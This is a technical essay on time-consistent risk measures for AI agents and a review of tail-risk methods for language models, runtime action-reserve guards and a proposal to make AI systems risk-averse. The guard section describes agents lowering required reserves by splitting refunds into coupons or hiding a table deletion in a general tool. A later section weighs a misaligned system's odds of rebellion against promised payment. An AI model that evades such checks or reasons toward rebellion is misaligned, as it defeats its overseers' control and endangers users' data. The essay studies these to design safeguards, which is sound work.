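Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of an unavoidable loss of 50. Otherwise it must choose between a certain loss of 25 and a gamble with a 2% chance of losing 100. The table gives each plan's CVaR at 10%.

| When the agent calculates the risk | Cautious plan: accept the loss of 25 | Risky plan: gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 59 |
| At the choice | 25 | 20 |

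At the start, the worst 10% of cases under the cautious plan all have a loss of 50, so the plan's CVaR is 50. Under the risky plan, the worst 10% is made up of 1.8% with a loss of 100 and 8.2% with a loss of 50, so the CVaR is (1.8 + 4.1)/0.1 = 59. The agent therefore plans to be cautious. But if it reaches the choice, the gamble's CVaR is 0.02 × 100/0.1 = 20, which is less than the certain loss of 25, so it gambles. The certain loss did not affect the first calculation because it fell outside the worst 10%, but it counts in full in the second.

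A regulator with a cap of 55 would approve the cautious plan and reject the risky one. The agent would then carry out the risky plan and pass every later check, because its CVaR would be 50 if the unavoidable loss occurs and 20 if it does not. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example, in which a plan is unacceptable today but acceptable tomorrow in every state. They warn that time-inconsistent measures can also make a robot seek losses.

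### The theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer

Few law-invariant measures avoid such reversals. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, consider dynamic risk measures that are monotone and translation invariant and give a loss of zero a risk of zero. They add three conditions:

- The risk at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the total loss.
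- The measure is time-consistent.
- The measure is relevant, which means that a fixed loss with any positive probability, and no gain otherwise, has a positive risk.

They also assume that new continuous randomness arrives at every step. The measure must then be

ρ_t(L) = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θL) | information at time t]

for some θ, with the expected loss as the limit at θ = 0 and the worst case as the limit at θ = ∞. A negative θ gives a risk-seeking measure. The measure is convex only if θ is zero or more, and coherent only in the two limiting cases. The original proof used infinitely many periods, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two are enough.

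The proof starts with a coin toss that wins or loses a tiny amount ε and has risk η. In a random walk made of such tosses, with η subtracted after each one, every step has zero risk, so by time consistency the walk's risk equals its starting value whenever it stops. Stopping the walk at suitable times can approximate the distribution of any bounded loss, and law invariance then gives that loss the same risk as the stopped walk. The risk of every bounded loss therefore depends only on how the risk measure treats tiny coin tosses, which the single number θ describes.

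With θ = 0.05, the agent in the example is cautious throughout. The cautious plan has an entropic risk of 29.4 at the start and 25 at the choice, compared with 31.3 and 27.5 for the risky plan. The expected exponential is a sum over branches, and the branch with the unavoidable loss adds the same amount to both plans, so it can't change which plan has the lower risk.

The entropic measure satisfies positive homogeneity only at θ = 0 or θ = ∞, because doubling a loss has the same effect as doubling θ and then doubling the result. At θ = 0 the measure is the expected loss, which gives no extra weight to large losses. At θ = ∞ it is the worst case, which rules out any policy that could cause a large loss. A regulator who wants something in between has to give up positive homogeneity, law invariance or time consistency.

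| Measure | Law-invariant | Positively homogeneous | Time-consistent | Sensitive to large losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR, recalculated at each step | Yes | Yes | No | Only for positions with no expected gain |
| Nested CVaR | No | Yes | Yes | Only for positions with no expected gain |

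More measures are time-consistent if translation invariance is not required. Kupper and Schachermayer prove that a law-invariant, time-consistent measure that is strictly monotone and meets some continuity conditions is the certainty equivalent of an expected utility. A limit on the expected value of the loss raised to the power 1.2 is therefore also time-consistent, and this expected value can be finite for heavy-tailed losses. But the agent must apply the power to its total loss, including past losses, so its caution depends on them. With the entropic measure, past losses add the same constant to every option.

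### Committing to the first plan

The agent could also keep using CVaR but follow its first plan without rescoring the options. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) calls this precommitted CVaR and distinguishes it from fixed CVaR, which reapplies the same level at each decision.

One objection is that the agent's choice then depends on events that can no longer happen. If the unavoidable loss were 0 instead of 50, the CVaR at the start would be 18 for the risky plan and 25 for the cautious one, so the committed agent would choose the risky plan, even though it has already escaped that loss by the time it chooses. Majumdar and Pavone hold that a robot's decisions should not depend on scenarios it knows cannot occur.

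A regulator, though, has to consider outcomes that did not happen in this run, because they happen in others. In 10,000 runs, about 1,000 end in the unavoidable loss of 50. If the agent gambles in the other 9,000, about 180 of them lose 100, and the average loss in the worst 1,000 runs rises from 50 to 59. A regulator who capped the average loss in the worst 10% of runs has good reason to hold the agent to its plan.

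Whether a policy counts as time-consistent also depends on the conditional risk measures used to judge it later. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that for almost any policy that no alternative beats uniformly, one can construct conditional risk measures under which it remains optimal. Their construction compares the policy with each alternative only on events where the alternative does no better. In the example, it judges the gamble only on the 2% of cases in which it loses, where it scores 100 against 25. This makes the committed plan formally consistent, but it also makes the label easy to obtain. A developer who calls a policy time-consistent should therefore have to choose the conditional measures in advance and disclose them.

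### Keeping the risk budget in the state

A committed agent has to remember enough of the past to follow its plan. For CVaR, it is enough to add the loss so far to the state. The minimum formula for CVaR uses a threshold z, and once z is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the expected excess of its total loss over z. It can do this by ordinary backward induction on the enlarged state, as *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* explains, and then search for the best z. With z = 50, the certain loss of 25 causes no excess, while the gamble has an expected excess of 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the agent keeps to the cautious plan.

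*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that an agent does not need the extra variable if it only decides when to stop and its payoff depends only on the time and current state. The agent still has to keep the original threshold.

An awkward side effect of this method is that the agent becomes less cautious after doing more harm. An agent that has lost nothing ignores a loss of 45, because the total stays below 50. An agent that has already lost 60 counts every further unit equally, so it chooses a gamble with an expected loss of 2 over a certain loss of 25.

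Another method stores the remaining risk level, which is easier to handle than a running total because it always lies between 0 and 1. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe the theorem behind it. If branch i has probability pᵢ, then

CVaR_α(L) = max over ξ of Σ pᵢ ξᵢ CVaR_{αξᵢ}(L in branch i),

where each ξᵢ is between 0 and 1/α and the products pᵢξᵢ add up to 1. For the risky plan, the worst case gives the branch with the choice a ξ of 0.2. The level there falls from 10% to 2%, at which the gamble has a CVaR of 100, and the total is 0.82 × 50 + 0.18 × 100 = 59. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) likewise describes precommitted CVaR as an adjustment of the level over time.

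The theorem is correct for a fixed policy, but using it to search for the best policy can fail. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of losing 10, and otherwise chooses between a certain loss of 20 and a 10% chance of losing 100. At a level of 50%, the two plans have CVaRs of 20 and 19, but the recursion gives 15. The recursion assumes that the agent can take the certain loss if the worst case gives the choice a low level and gamble if the worst case gives it a high level, but a real agent has to settle on one action.

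Godbout and Durand prove that such errors can make a policy look safer than it is, but never riskier. They also give a problem in which no single policy is optimal for every starting level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

### Nesting one-step measures

Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting for robots, with a distortion measure such as CVaR at each step, and some methods for language models also nest their risk measures. In the example, nested CVaR first gives the two options risks of 25 and 20. It then takes the worst 10% of the first step, which gives 50 for both plans. An agent that plans backwards will choose the gamble and stick to that choice. But the regulator's score of 50 understates the plan's average loss in the worst tenth of runs, which is 59.

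Because of the tie at 50, an agent that looked only at the first score could also pick the cautious plan and then abandon it when it reached the choice. Shapiro and Li point out that an agent may later abandon a plan that was optimal under a nested measure if the one-step measures are not strictly monotone.

Nesting usually has the opposite fault of being too cautious. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) warns that a nested measure can be much more conservative than a static one, and harder to interpret. Suppose a loss of 100 occurs only if three safeguards fail one after another, each with a probability of 10%. The chance of the loss is 0.1%, so its static CVaR at 10% is 1. Its nested CVaR is 100, because the calculation at each step counts only the worst 10% of outcomes, in which the next safeguard fails. In an example from *Two steps to risk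 sensitivity*, an agent using nested CVaR accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

Both faults come from how the measures limit changes to probabilities. At a level of 10%, the nested measure can make an event up to ten times as likely at each step, which compounds to a factor of up to 1,000 over three steps. The static measure can make any complete run at most ten times as likely, but it can raise the probability of an event at a single step by more than that. In the risky plan, it raises the gamble's chance of failure from 2% to 100%, which the nested measure's limit at each step does not allow.

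The nested score also depends on when information arrives. If the agent learns the state of all three safeguards at once, the nested CVaR falls from 100 to 1, even though the loss has the same distribution. Beiglböck and colleagues consider ordinary law invariance too strong for this reason. They propose adapted law invariance, which requires two losses to have equal risk only if they have the same distribution and information about them arrives in the same way. They prove that a relevant, time-consistent measure satisfying a continuity condition is adapted law invariant exactly when it can be built by nesting law-invariant one-step measures.

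Timing matters when the agent can act on early information. In the safeguards example, the agent can't act on what it learns, yet its measured risk rises a hundredfold merely because it checks the safeguards one by one. If the agent's own observations determine the steps, a nested cap gives it a reason not to observe. The designer can remove this incentive by fixing the steps in advance.

A nested score is also hard to check. A regulator can estimate static CVaR from the total losses of past runs, but nested CVaR requires the distribution of outcomes at every step. Majumdar and Pavone concede that a nested measure is harder to interpret than a static measure of the total loss, and they leave open whether a time-consistent measure can avoid this. The measure they recommend satisfies their six axioms only at individual steps. By Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem, the expected loss and the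 worst case are the only measures of the total loss that satisfy all six axioms and time consistency.

### Changing one's caution while learning

An agent that learns about the world may have good reason to change its attitude to risk. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) keeps the measure fixed and nests it over the agent's changing beliefs about an unknown model. If a designer instead uses θ to express distrust of the model and lowers θ as evidence accumulates, the agent loses full time consistency.

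Acciaio and Penner (2010), in *Dynamic risk measures*, discuss a weaker condition, rejection consistency, which requires today's risk number to be at least the risk, measured today, of tomorrow's risk number. They consider it particularly suitable for regulators because updates then stay on the safe side. Lowering θ on a fixed schedule satisfies this condition, since tomorrow's risk number is lower than it would be with today's θ. Static CVaR violates it, because the loss behind three safeguards has a CVaR of 1 today, while the risk of tomorrow's number is 10.

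### Discounting

Discounting can bring reversals back even under the entropic measure. Suppose that in ten steps the agent will face the same choice between a certain loss of 25 and a 2% chance of losing 100, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step and θ = 0.05. Discounting shrinks both losses to 35%, which makes the agent less averse to the gamble. At the start, the certain loss has a risk of 8.7 and the gamble has a risk of 1.8, so the agent plans to gamble. When it reaches the choice and recalculates, the risks are 25 and 27.5, so it takes the certain loss.

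Recursive entropic risk avoids this by discounting the risk of what follows at each step instead of discounting the losses first. At the start, the certain loss then has a risk of 8.7 and the gamble 9.6, so the plan is cautious too. Mortensen and Talebi show that the recursive version always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Learning that policy can take many samples. For rewards between 0 and 1 and θ = 1, their lower bound on the number of samples contains a factor of about 22,000 at an effective horizon of 10 steps and about 485 million at 20.

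A discount factor also determines how much weight the measure gives to late harm. *Ergodic Risk Measures* notes that even with a factor of 0.999, losses after 6,000 steps hardly count. An agent that takes one step per second reaches that point in 100 minutes. A loss of a million then counts as about 2,500 (0.25%), and with a factor of 0.99 it would count as practically nothing. Discounting may suit revenue, but a regulator has little reason to treat a deleted database as less serious because the agent had been running for two hours.

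### Budgets per step and per lifetime

A time-consistent measure lets a designer add up limits over time. If the conditional risk of each step's loss is at most k whatever has happened before, then for two steps

ρ₀(L₁ + L₂) = ρ₀(L₁ + ρ₁(L₂)) ≤ ρ₀(L₁) + k ≤ 2k,

and for n steps the total risk is at most nk. This does not require subadditivity. Recalculated CVaR gives no such guarantee. If all the losses in the first example fall in the second step, the risky plan has no loss in the first step and a conditional CVaR of at most 50 in the second, but its total CVaR is 59.

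The bound can be very loose under nested CVaR. Suppose an agent has an independent 1% chance of losing 10 at each of 100 steps. Its CVaR at 10% is 1 per step, so the nested total is 100. In the worst tenth of its lifetimes, the agent loses only about 30 on average, and its expected loss over all lifetimes is 10.

A lifetime budget limits total risk directly, but the agent can use all of it in one situation. Mortensen and Talebi note that limiting the risk of a whole run may still let the agent visit high-risk states. For example, if the lifetime chance of deleting a database may not exceed 1%, the agent can delete it with certainty in a situation that arises in 1% of runs. An agent can exploit a total KL budget in a similar way, as in the teacher experiment. A limit of 1% per step prevents this, but over 1,000 steps it allows deletion to become almost certain. A designer can impose both limits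 to bound the total risk and the risk in any single situation.

The designer also has to define the agent's lifetime. An agent that restarts every day with a new budget of 1% can have a 97% chance of causing at least one deletion in a year.

### Agents that never stop learning

*Ergodic Risk Measures* argues that neither static nor nested measures suit an agent that learns indefinitely. It requires that the agent can calculate its risk from a finite memory, and that new observations can always affect its risk assessments and behaviour. A static measure with a fixed end date ignores everything after that date, and one without an end date requires unlimited memory.

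Time consistency restricts only rankings that hold in every state tomorrow, so future observations can still change how risky one loss is relative to another. For example, the expected loss is time-consistent, and an agent that minimises it can change its ranking of two losses whenever it learns something. The argument against nested measures is therefore weaker, because it assumes that time consistency rules out such changes. A better objection is that nesting requires a model of everything the agent might later observe, which is hard to supply if the world can change in unforeseen ways.

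The proposed alternative is an ergodic risk measure, a dynamic measure that does not strictly enforce time consistency and that the agent can calculate accurately from recent experience. The main example is the long-run average of the risk of each step. In one test, an agent could stay in a state where it lost about 0.7 per step or in one where it lost about 0.2 half the time and about 1.0 the other half. When the researchers changed the agent's CVaR level from 90% to 10% after 50,000 steps, it moved from the variable state to the steady one. In a second test, the losses changed twice, and the agent found the state with the lower CVaR each time.

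This measure describes the worst steps, not the worst lifetimes, so it does not distinguish a hundred scattered failures from a hundred in a row. The theory for choosing actions also assumes the agent can get from any state to any other. Both tests met this assumption, but an agent that can permanently destroy a database does not.

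## Tail-risk limits in training and running language models

Most attempts to limit the tail risk of language models start from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that caps a model's expected cost. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a single reward learned from people's judgements of its responses. In Safe RLHF, people separately compare pairs of responses for helpfulness, to train a reward model, and for harmfulness, to train a cost model. Training then maximises the language model's expected reward, minus a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point, while keeping its expected cost below a threshold.

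Expected cost is a coherent risk measure, but it is not sensitive to large losses. A model whose responses cost −1 in 99% of cases and 99 in the rest has an expected cost of zero, so it meets a cap of zero. Liu, Wu and colleagues object to expected-cost caps for this reason in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026). A later version of Safe RLHF requires high confidence that the expected cost is below the cap. This guards against sampling error in the average, but it still allows rare, large costs if the average is low enough.

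The cost scale also limits what any tail measure can detect. The cost model learns from comparisons, so if one response's cost is d higher than another's, the odds that people would call it more harmful are exp(d) to 1. A gap of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1. Because the scale measures how reliably people agree on which response is worse, a response that does a million times as much harm as an insult may have a cost only a few units higher.

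### Stochastic dominance over a reference policy

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method meant to improve a new policy's whole cost distribution relative to a reference policy's. The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, under which the new policy is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. The new policy is then no riskier under any monotone, law-invariant risk measure, so nobody has to choose a measure or a tail level. Dominance also requires only a ranking of responses by harm, which suits a cost scale learned from comparisons.

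Two policies often do not dominate each other in either direction, so RAD trains on a score instead. Let L be the cost of the new policy and L₀ the cost of the reference, and let φ be the weights of a spectral risk measure. Improvements and deteriorations at each level u then add up to

G = ∫₀¹ φ(u) max(0, VaR_u(L₀) − VaR_u(L)) du

H = ∫₀¹ φ(u) max(0, VaR_u(L) − VaR_u(L₀)) du.

RAD maximises reward, minus a KL penalty, subject to G ≥ κ. H does not appear in the constraint.

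Suppose the reference always costs 1, and the new policy costs 0 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the rest. The expected cost rises from 1 to 10, so a cap of 1 on expected cost would reject the new policy. With equal weights, H is 9.99, but G is 0.99, almost the highest value possible if costs cannot be negative, so RAD's constraint accepts the policy for any κ up to 0.99.

Weighting the tail does not solve the problem. With the weights of CVaR at 10%, G is 0.9 even though CVaR has risen from 1 to 100, and G stays the same if the worst cost rises from 1,000 to a billion.

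When the weights are equal and the reference has a fixed cost, the constraint caps expected cost, with any cost above the reference's counted as equal to it. How far a cost exceeds the reference's therefore makes no difference, much as an agent with limited liability disregards losses beyond its liability. The cost part of the training signal is also the same for a response with a cost of 2 as for one with a cost of 1,000.

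As a risk measure, −G is monotone and law-invariant. It is not translation invariant, because adding 1 to a loss already above the reference does not change G. It is also not convex. A loss of 2,000 with 1% probability, and zero otherwise, has a G of 0.99. The average of two such losses that never occur together is 1,000 with 2% probability, so G falls to 0.98 and the measured risk rises.

The theorem that links RAD to spectral measures is correct, but it has a condition. If ρ is the spectral measure with weights φ, then

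ρ(L₀) − ρ(L) = G − H.

Requiring G ≥ κ therefore guarantees that the risk falls by at least κ only if H is zero. Chittepu and colleagues state this condition and add that H typically approaches zero as training converges. Rather than rely on convergence, a designer could also require H ≤ ε, which would guarantee that the risk falls by at least κ − ε. But H is hard to estimate, because a batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing none of the 1% with a cost of 1,000.

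### What RAD's experiments show

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, with reward and cost models learned from BeaverTails, a collection of safety comparisons. Before this training, the model's expected cost was about 0 and 55% of its responses counted as safe. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a matching threshold of −10. Each version of RAD used different weights, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

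| Method | Safe responses | Fall in its own risk measure, compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins and losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0%, 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR at 10% | 88% | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6%, 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR at 10% | 97% | 56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6%, 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2%, 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7%, 25.5% |
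| RAD, power weights | 96% | 9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4%, 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0%, 19.9% |

The risk figures have a different scale in each row, so only their signs and their size relative to the spread are informative. The clearest result is for the CVaR version, which lowered CVaR but had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, the trade-off a tail measure should produce. According to the reward model, the CVaR, VaR and linear versions were less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the other four were about equally helpful.

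Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD's models as consistently safer than the baselines, but two of the seven versions produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF. RAD also used a different training algorithm, but this probably does not explain the gains, because the version with equal weights, which is close to an expected-cost cap when H is small, did about as well as Safe RLHF.

On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that none of the models had trained on, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The power and exponential versions had the clearest advantage there. The CVaR version won only slightly more often than it lost.

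These experiments would have revealed the failure in the test case if it had occurred on that scale, because the reported risk figures estimate G − H and a large H would have made them negative. But they do not establish dominance, because a policy can lower its CVaR while making its worst 0.1% of responses worse, and detecting this requires a separate figure for H.

### Harm, drift, reward and disagreement

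Several other methods also call themselves risk-averse, but they apply their risk measures to quite different quantities.

| Method | What the risk concerns | Measure | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Harm | Expected cost | Coherent, but not sensitive to large losses |
| RAD | Harm, compared with a reference policy | Weighted sum of improvements | Monotone and law-invariant, but not convex |
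| Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment | Harm, and drift from the reference model | Nested measure over tokens | Time-consistent if each step is monotone; not law-invariant in general |
| Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization | Drift from the reference model | Nested measure over tokens | Convex and translation invariant at each step |
| Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning | Reward, less a penalty for drift | CVaR for each prompt, averaged over prompts | Coherent, but not law-invariant across prompts |
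| DARC | Disagreement between raters | Entropic | Convex and law-invariant |

The two nested methods come from the same group. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, criticise Safe RLHF as risk-neutral. Their method limits drift from the reference model and rare, severe harms, and they report that it greatly reduces tail risk while keeping responses helpful. Nested measures can get stricter with every step, so one that treats each token as a step may be very strict on long responses.

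Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) add a term for drift from the reference model. They apply a risk measure at each token to the log-ratio of the reference model's probabilities to the new model's, and sum the results. They require the measure to be convex and translation invariant. They do not list monotonicity, but their main examples, CVaR and the entropic measure, are monotone.

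They report a better balance between learning preferences and limiting drift on film reviews, the Anthropic HH dialogues and the AlpacaEval benchmark. But the term that limits drift does not measure harm. If the risk measure is a plain average, this term is the KL divergence of the base policy from the new one. In the running example, that divergence is infinite if the software agent always takes the harmless action A, but 0.0096 nats if it deletes the customer database once in a hundred runs.

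### An adjustable level of CVaR

An earlier method, RA-RLHF, trains a model to maximise the average reward of its worst responses, after a penalty for drift. RA-RLHF fixes the level α during training. Liu and colleagues train one model for many levels, so a user can choose α when running it. A small network turns the chosen α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters.

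They trained mainly with Pythia-70M, a very small model, at levels from 10% to 90%, and tested it at levels in between. In the safety task, the untrained model's harm score, where lower is better, had a CVaR of 2.83 at the 20% level. Training at 90% lowered this to −5.57, and training a separate model at 20% lowered it to −8.58. The adjustable model reached −8.54, almost as low as the separate model.

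Training at a stricter level also had little downside in this task. A model trained at 10% had a CVaR of −9.14 at the 80% level, compared with −9.21 for a model trained at 80%. In the same comparison on a second task, writing positive film reviews, the model trained at 10% scored 0.79 and the model trained at 80% scored 0.91, where higher is better, though results varied widely between training runs.

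One weakness of the measure as a limit on harm is that it takes the CVaR of the responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. Suppose 1% of all responses each cause 1,000 units of harm and the rest cause none. If every prompt carries this 1% risk, the measure at the 10% level is 100. If instead 1% of prompts always lead to the harmful response, it is only 10, the same as the expected harm. A model that reliably fails on rare prompts therefore gets no extra penalty for its tail. RAD avoids this by pooling all prompts before comparing quantiles.

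Second, the drift penalty can make a harmful response look milder. If training makes a response 100 times rarer than it is under the reference model, its penalised reward rises by 4.6 times the penalty weight. This increase is small if the weight is small, but it does not depend on how much harm the response does when it occurs.

### Disagreement between raters

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and chooses among several responses the model has already written. Each response has satisfaction scores R that vary between people, and DARC picks the response with the highest −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βR)], which is the negative of the entropic risk measure of −R. RVPO uses the same formula across criteria instead of raters.

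With β = 1, a response that nine raters score 9 and one scores 1 has a value of 3.3, although its mean score is 8.2. DARC would therefore prefer a response that everyone scores 5. This protects a minority who find a response very bad, as long as they are among the raters. If all the raters like a response that harms somebody else, the measured risk is zero.

A second version also caps the gap between the mean score and the entropic value. This cap is not monotone. A response that half the raters score 6 and the other half 10 has a gap of about 1.3, so a cap of 1 would exclude it in favour of one that everyone scores 5. A third version considers only responses whose entropic value is within ε of the best and picks the one with the least disagreement. It can also violate monotonicity, but the loss in entropic value is at most ε.

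Zou and colleagues had people rate responses to MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts. They used separate groups of raters to select responses and to evaluate them, which removes the selection bias of using the same scores for both. Selecting the response with the highest mean score gave an average rating of 7.56 overall and 6.73 in the worst tenth of prompts. The first version of DARC raised these ratings to 7.84 and 7.36, and the third to 8.08 and 7.62. The best of five other selection methods reached 7.26 in the worst tenth. The third version helped most where people disagreed most. It won 51 and lost 4 of 100 comparisons in the most disputed fifth of prompts, but won 11 and lost 9 in the least disputed fifth.

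Collecting several human scores for every response is too expensive in normal use, so Zou and colleagues also estimate disagreement by rewording a response and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. The estimate's rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.65, but it fell to 0.41 after they accounted for average reward and length. The estimate is useful for finding disputed prompts but too imprecise to serve as a cap.

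Like best-of-n, DARC can raise expected harm at most K-fold with K independent candidates, and this limit does not depend on any score.

### Rare harms and strong optimisation

None of these experiments tests very rare harms. RAD's CVaR version, the strictest setting of Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning and DARC's evaluation all use the worst 10% of cases. Suppose responses in that tail usually have a harm score of 5, but one response in 10,000 has a score of 25. These rare responses would raise CVaR at 10% by only 0.02, much less than the variation of about 0.2 between training runs in the adjustable model's results on the safety task. It would take about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such response.

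The experiments do not test strong optimisation against the measure either. Chittepu and colleagues counted safe responses with the same cost model that RAD trained against, so a harmful response that the cost model overlooked would count as safe. Their HarmBench comparison and the second judge used by Liu and colleagues reduce this problem. But adversarial prompts test whether an attacker can elicit harmful responses, and a model can also learn, without an attacker, to produce harm that its cost model misses. The models were also small or stayed close to a reference model, which left little room for such learning.

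A better test would use a simulated task whose true cost is known but hidden from the training process. The task would include a rare action that earns a high reward and does great damage. Researchers could then train for longer and with weaker penalties until the measured tail risk diverged from the true tail risk.

### Pricing actions as an agent takes them

A developer can also limit risk while an agent acts, however the agent was trained. *Insuring Every Action* describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Before the agent deletes data or pays money, the program estimates how much more loss the action might cause than a fixed safe alternative, such as recording the request for a person to review. It adds a safety margin to this estimate to get a reserve. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the program deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise, it carries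 out the safe alternative.

In a small trial, three language models worked on a live database. With a budget of 500, the program prevented every loss in all 30 runs. A budget of 6,500 was enough to cover the reserve of about 6,359 required for deleting a table that was still in use. Two of the models deleted it in all five runs, and the third in two of five. After the program first refused an action, the models proposed on average between 1.0 and 2.4 more actions that required a reserve.

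The method's statistical guarantee is weaker than its risk measure. If each reserve falls short with a small enough probability, the total loss stays within the total reserve with probability 1 − α. Like a VaR limit, this chance constraint does not limit the size of the loss in the remaining cases. The individual probabilities are also hard to check. With α = 5% spread evenly over 100 actions, each reserve may fall short at most 0.05% of the time, and confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 comparable actions without a shortfall.

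An agent can also try to lower the required reserve by splitting an action into smaller ones, as with VaR. In one test, a $500 refund required a reserve of 675, but ten $50 coupons required none. The revised rule adds up payments to the same customer and requires a reserve of 1.5 times the total above $50, so both now require 675. It also calculates the reserve for the whole set before the agent issues the first coupon, because otherwise the agent could issue some of them before the budget ran out.

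In another test, a command to delete a table through a general-purpose tool had a reserve of 230 instead of 1,000 until the program began inspecting the command itself. People wrote these tests by hand, and an agent under strong pressure to complete its task could look for gaps they missed.

### A risk attitude trained into the model

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power. The aim is to make cooperation attractive to a system whose goals turn out to differ from its developers' goals. Ideally the system would value wealth w, including expected future payments, at

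u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw).

This is the exponential utility behind the entropic risk measure, with θ = a, so the system's choices do not depend on how much it already owns.

Suppose a is 0.01 per dollar, and the system assigns a 50% probability to a rebellion succeeding, with nothing gained if it fails, and a 51% probability to developers keeping a promise of payment. Since u never exceeds 1, the rebellion is worth at most 0.5, however much the system could seize. A promised $394 is worth 0.51 × 0.9806, or about 0.5001, which is slightly more. A risk-neutral system would require a promise of more than half of what it could seize.

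The system has limited liability, because if it rebels and fails, it can lose no more than it owns, however much damage it does. The proposal addresses this by limiting how much the system values gains. This fails if the system thinks it is more likely to succeed in rebelling than to be paid, because then no payment is large enough. Too much risk aversion also causes trouble, because a system with a risk-aversion coefficient a above about 0.07 would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to the promised $394.

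Forethought also raises the objections that outsiders could offer the system more money and that training it to be risk-averse about money might change its character in other ways. The proposal has no experimental support yet, and Forethought suggests that companies start by measuring how risk-averse their current systems are.

This attitude concerns the system's own wealth, not harm to other people, so it gives the system no reason to avoid a 1% chance of deleting a customer's database unless its pay depends on the outcome. Forethought argues that payment schemes can create this link, as traders' bonuses do at hedge funds.

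A limit on actions works regardless of the system's goals, and an auditor can inspect its rules. But it covers only actions that pass through the program, so it can be bypassed with a stolen password. A trained attitude would still apply in that case, but nobody can inspect it directly, and it may not carry over to situations unlike those in training. Since the two fail in different circumstances, a developer has good reason to use both.

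### Whose attitude to risk

Each of these methods requires someone to choose α, θ or a budget. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* introduces three papers on whose attitude to risk an agent should have. The first compares two views of the agent. Treating it as a proxy for its user suggests matching the user's attitude, while treating it as an off-the-shelf tool suggests a standard attitude that users know when they choose it. The second paper concerns developers, who may be legally and morally responsible for a reckless agent and so have an interest in limiting the range of risk attitudes an agent can have.

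The third paper compares ways of fitting an agent to its user, including imitation, prompting and learning from preferences, and finds some ways of measuring people's risk attitudes much more reliable than others. When Liu and colleagues stated the desired risk level in the prompt, the untrained model's CVaR at the 20% level fell from 2.83 to −0.98, far short of the −8.54 that training achieved. But their model had only 70 million parameters, and models that small follow instructions poorly, so prompting may work better with larger ones.

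The user's attitude to risk is a reasonable guide for losses that the user bears. Someone may want an agent to take chances with their own savings, but that does not justify exposing other people's medical records. An adjustable α that applies to a single combined reward cannot treat the user's losses differently from other people's. The designer would have to record the two separately, let the user choose the limit on their own losses, and leave the limit on other people's losses to the developer or a regulator.
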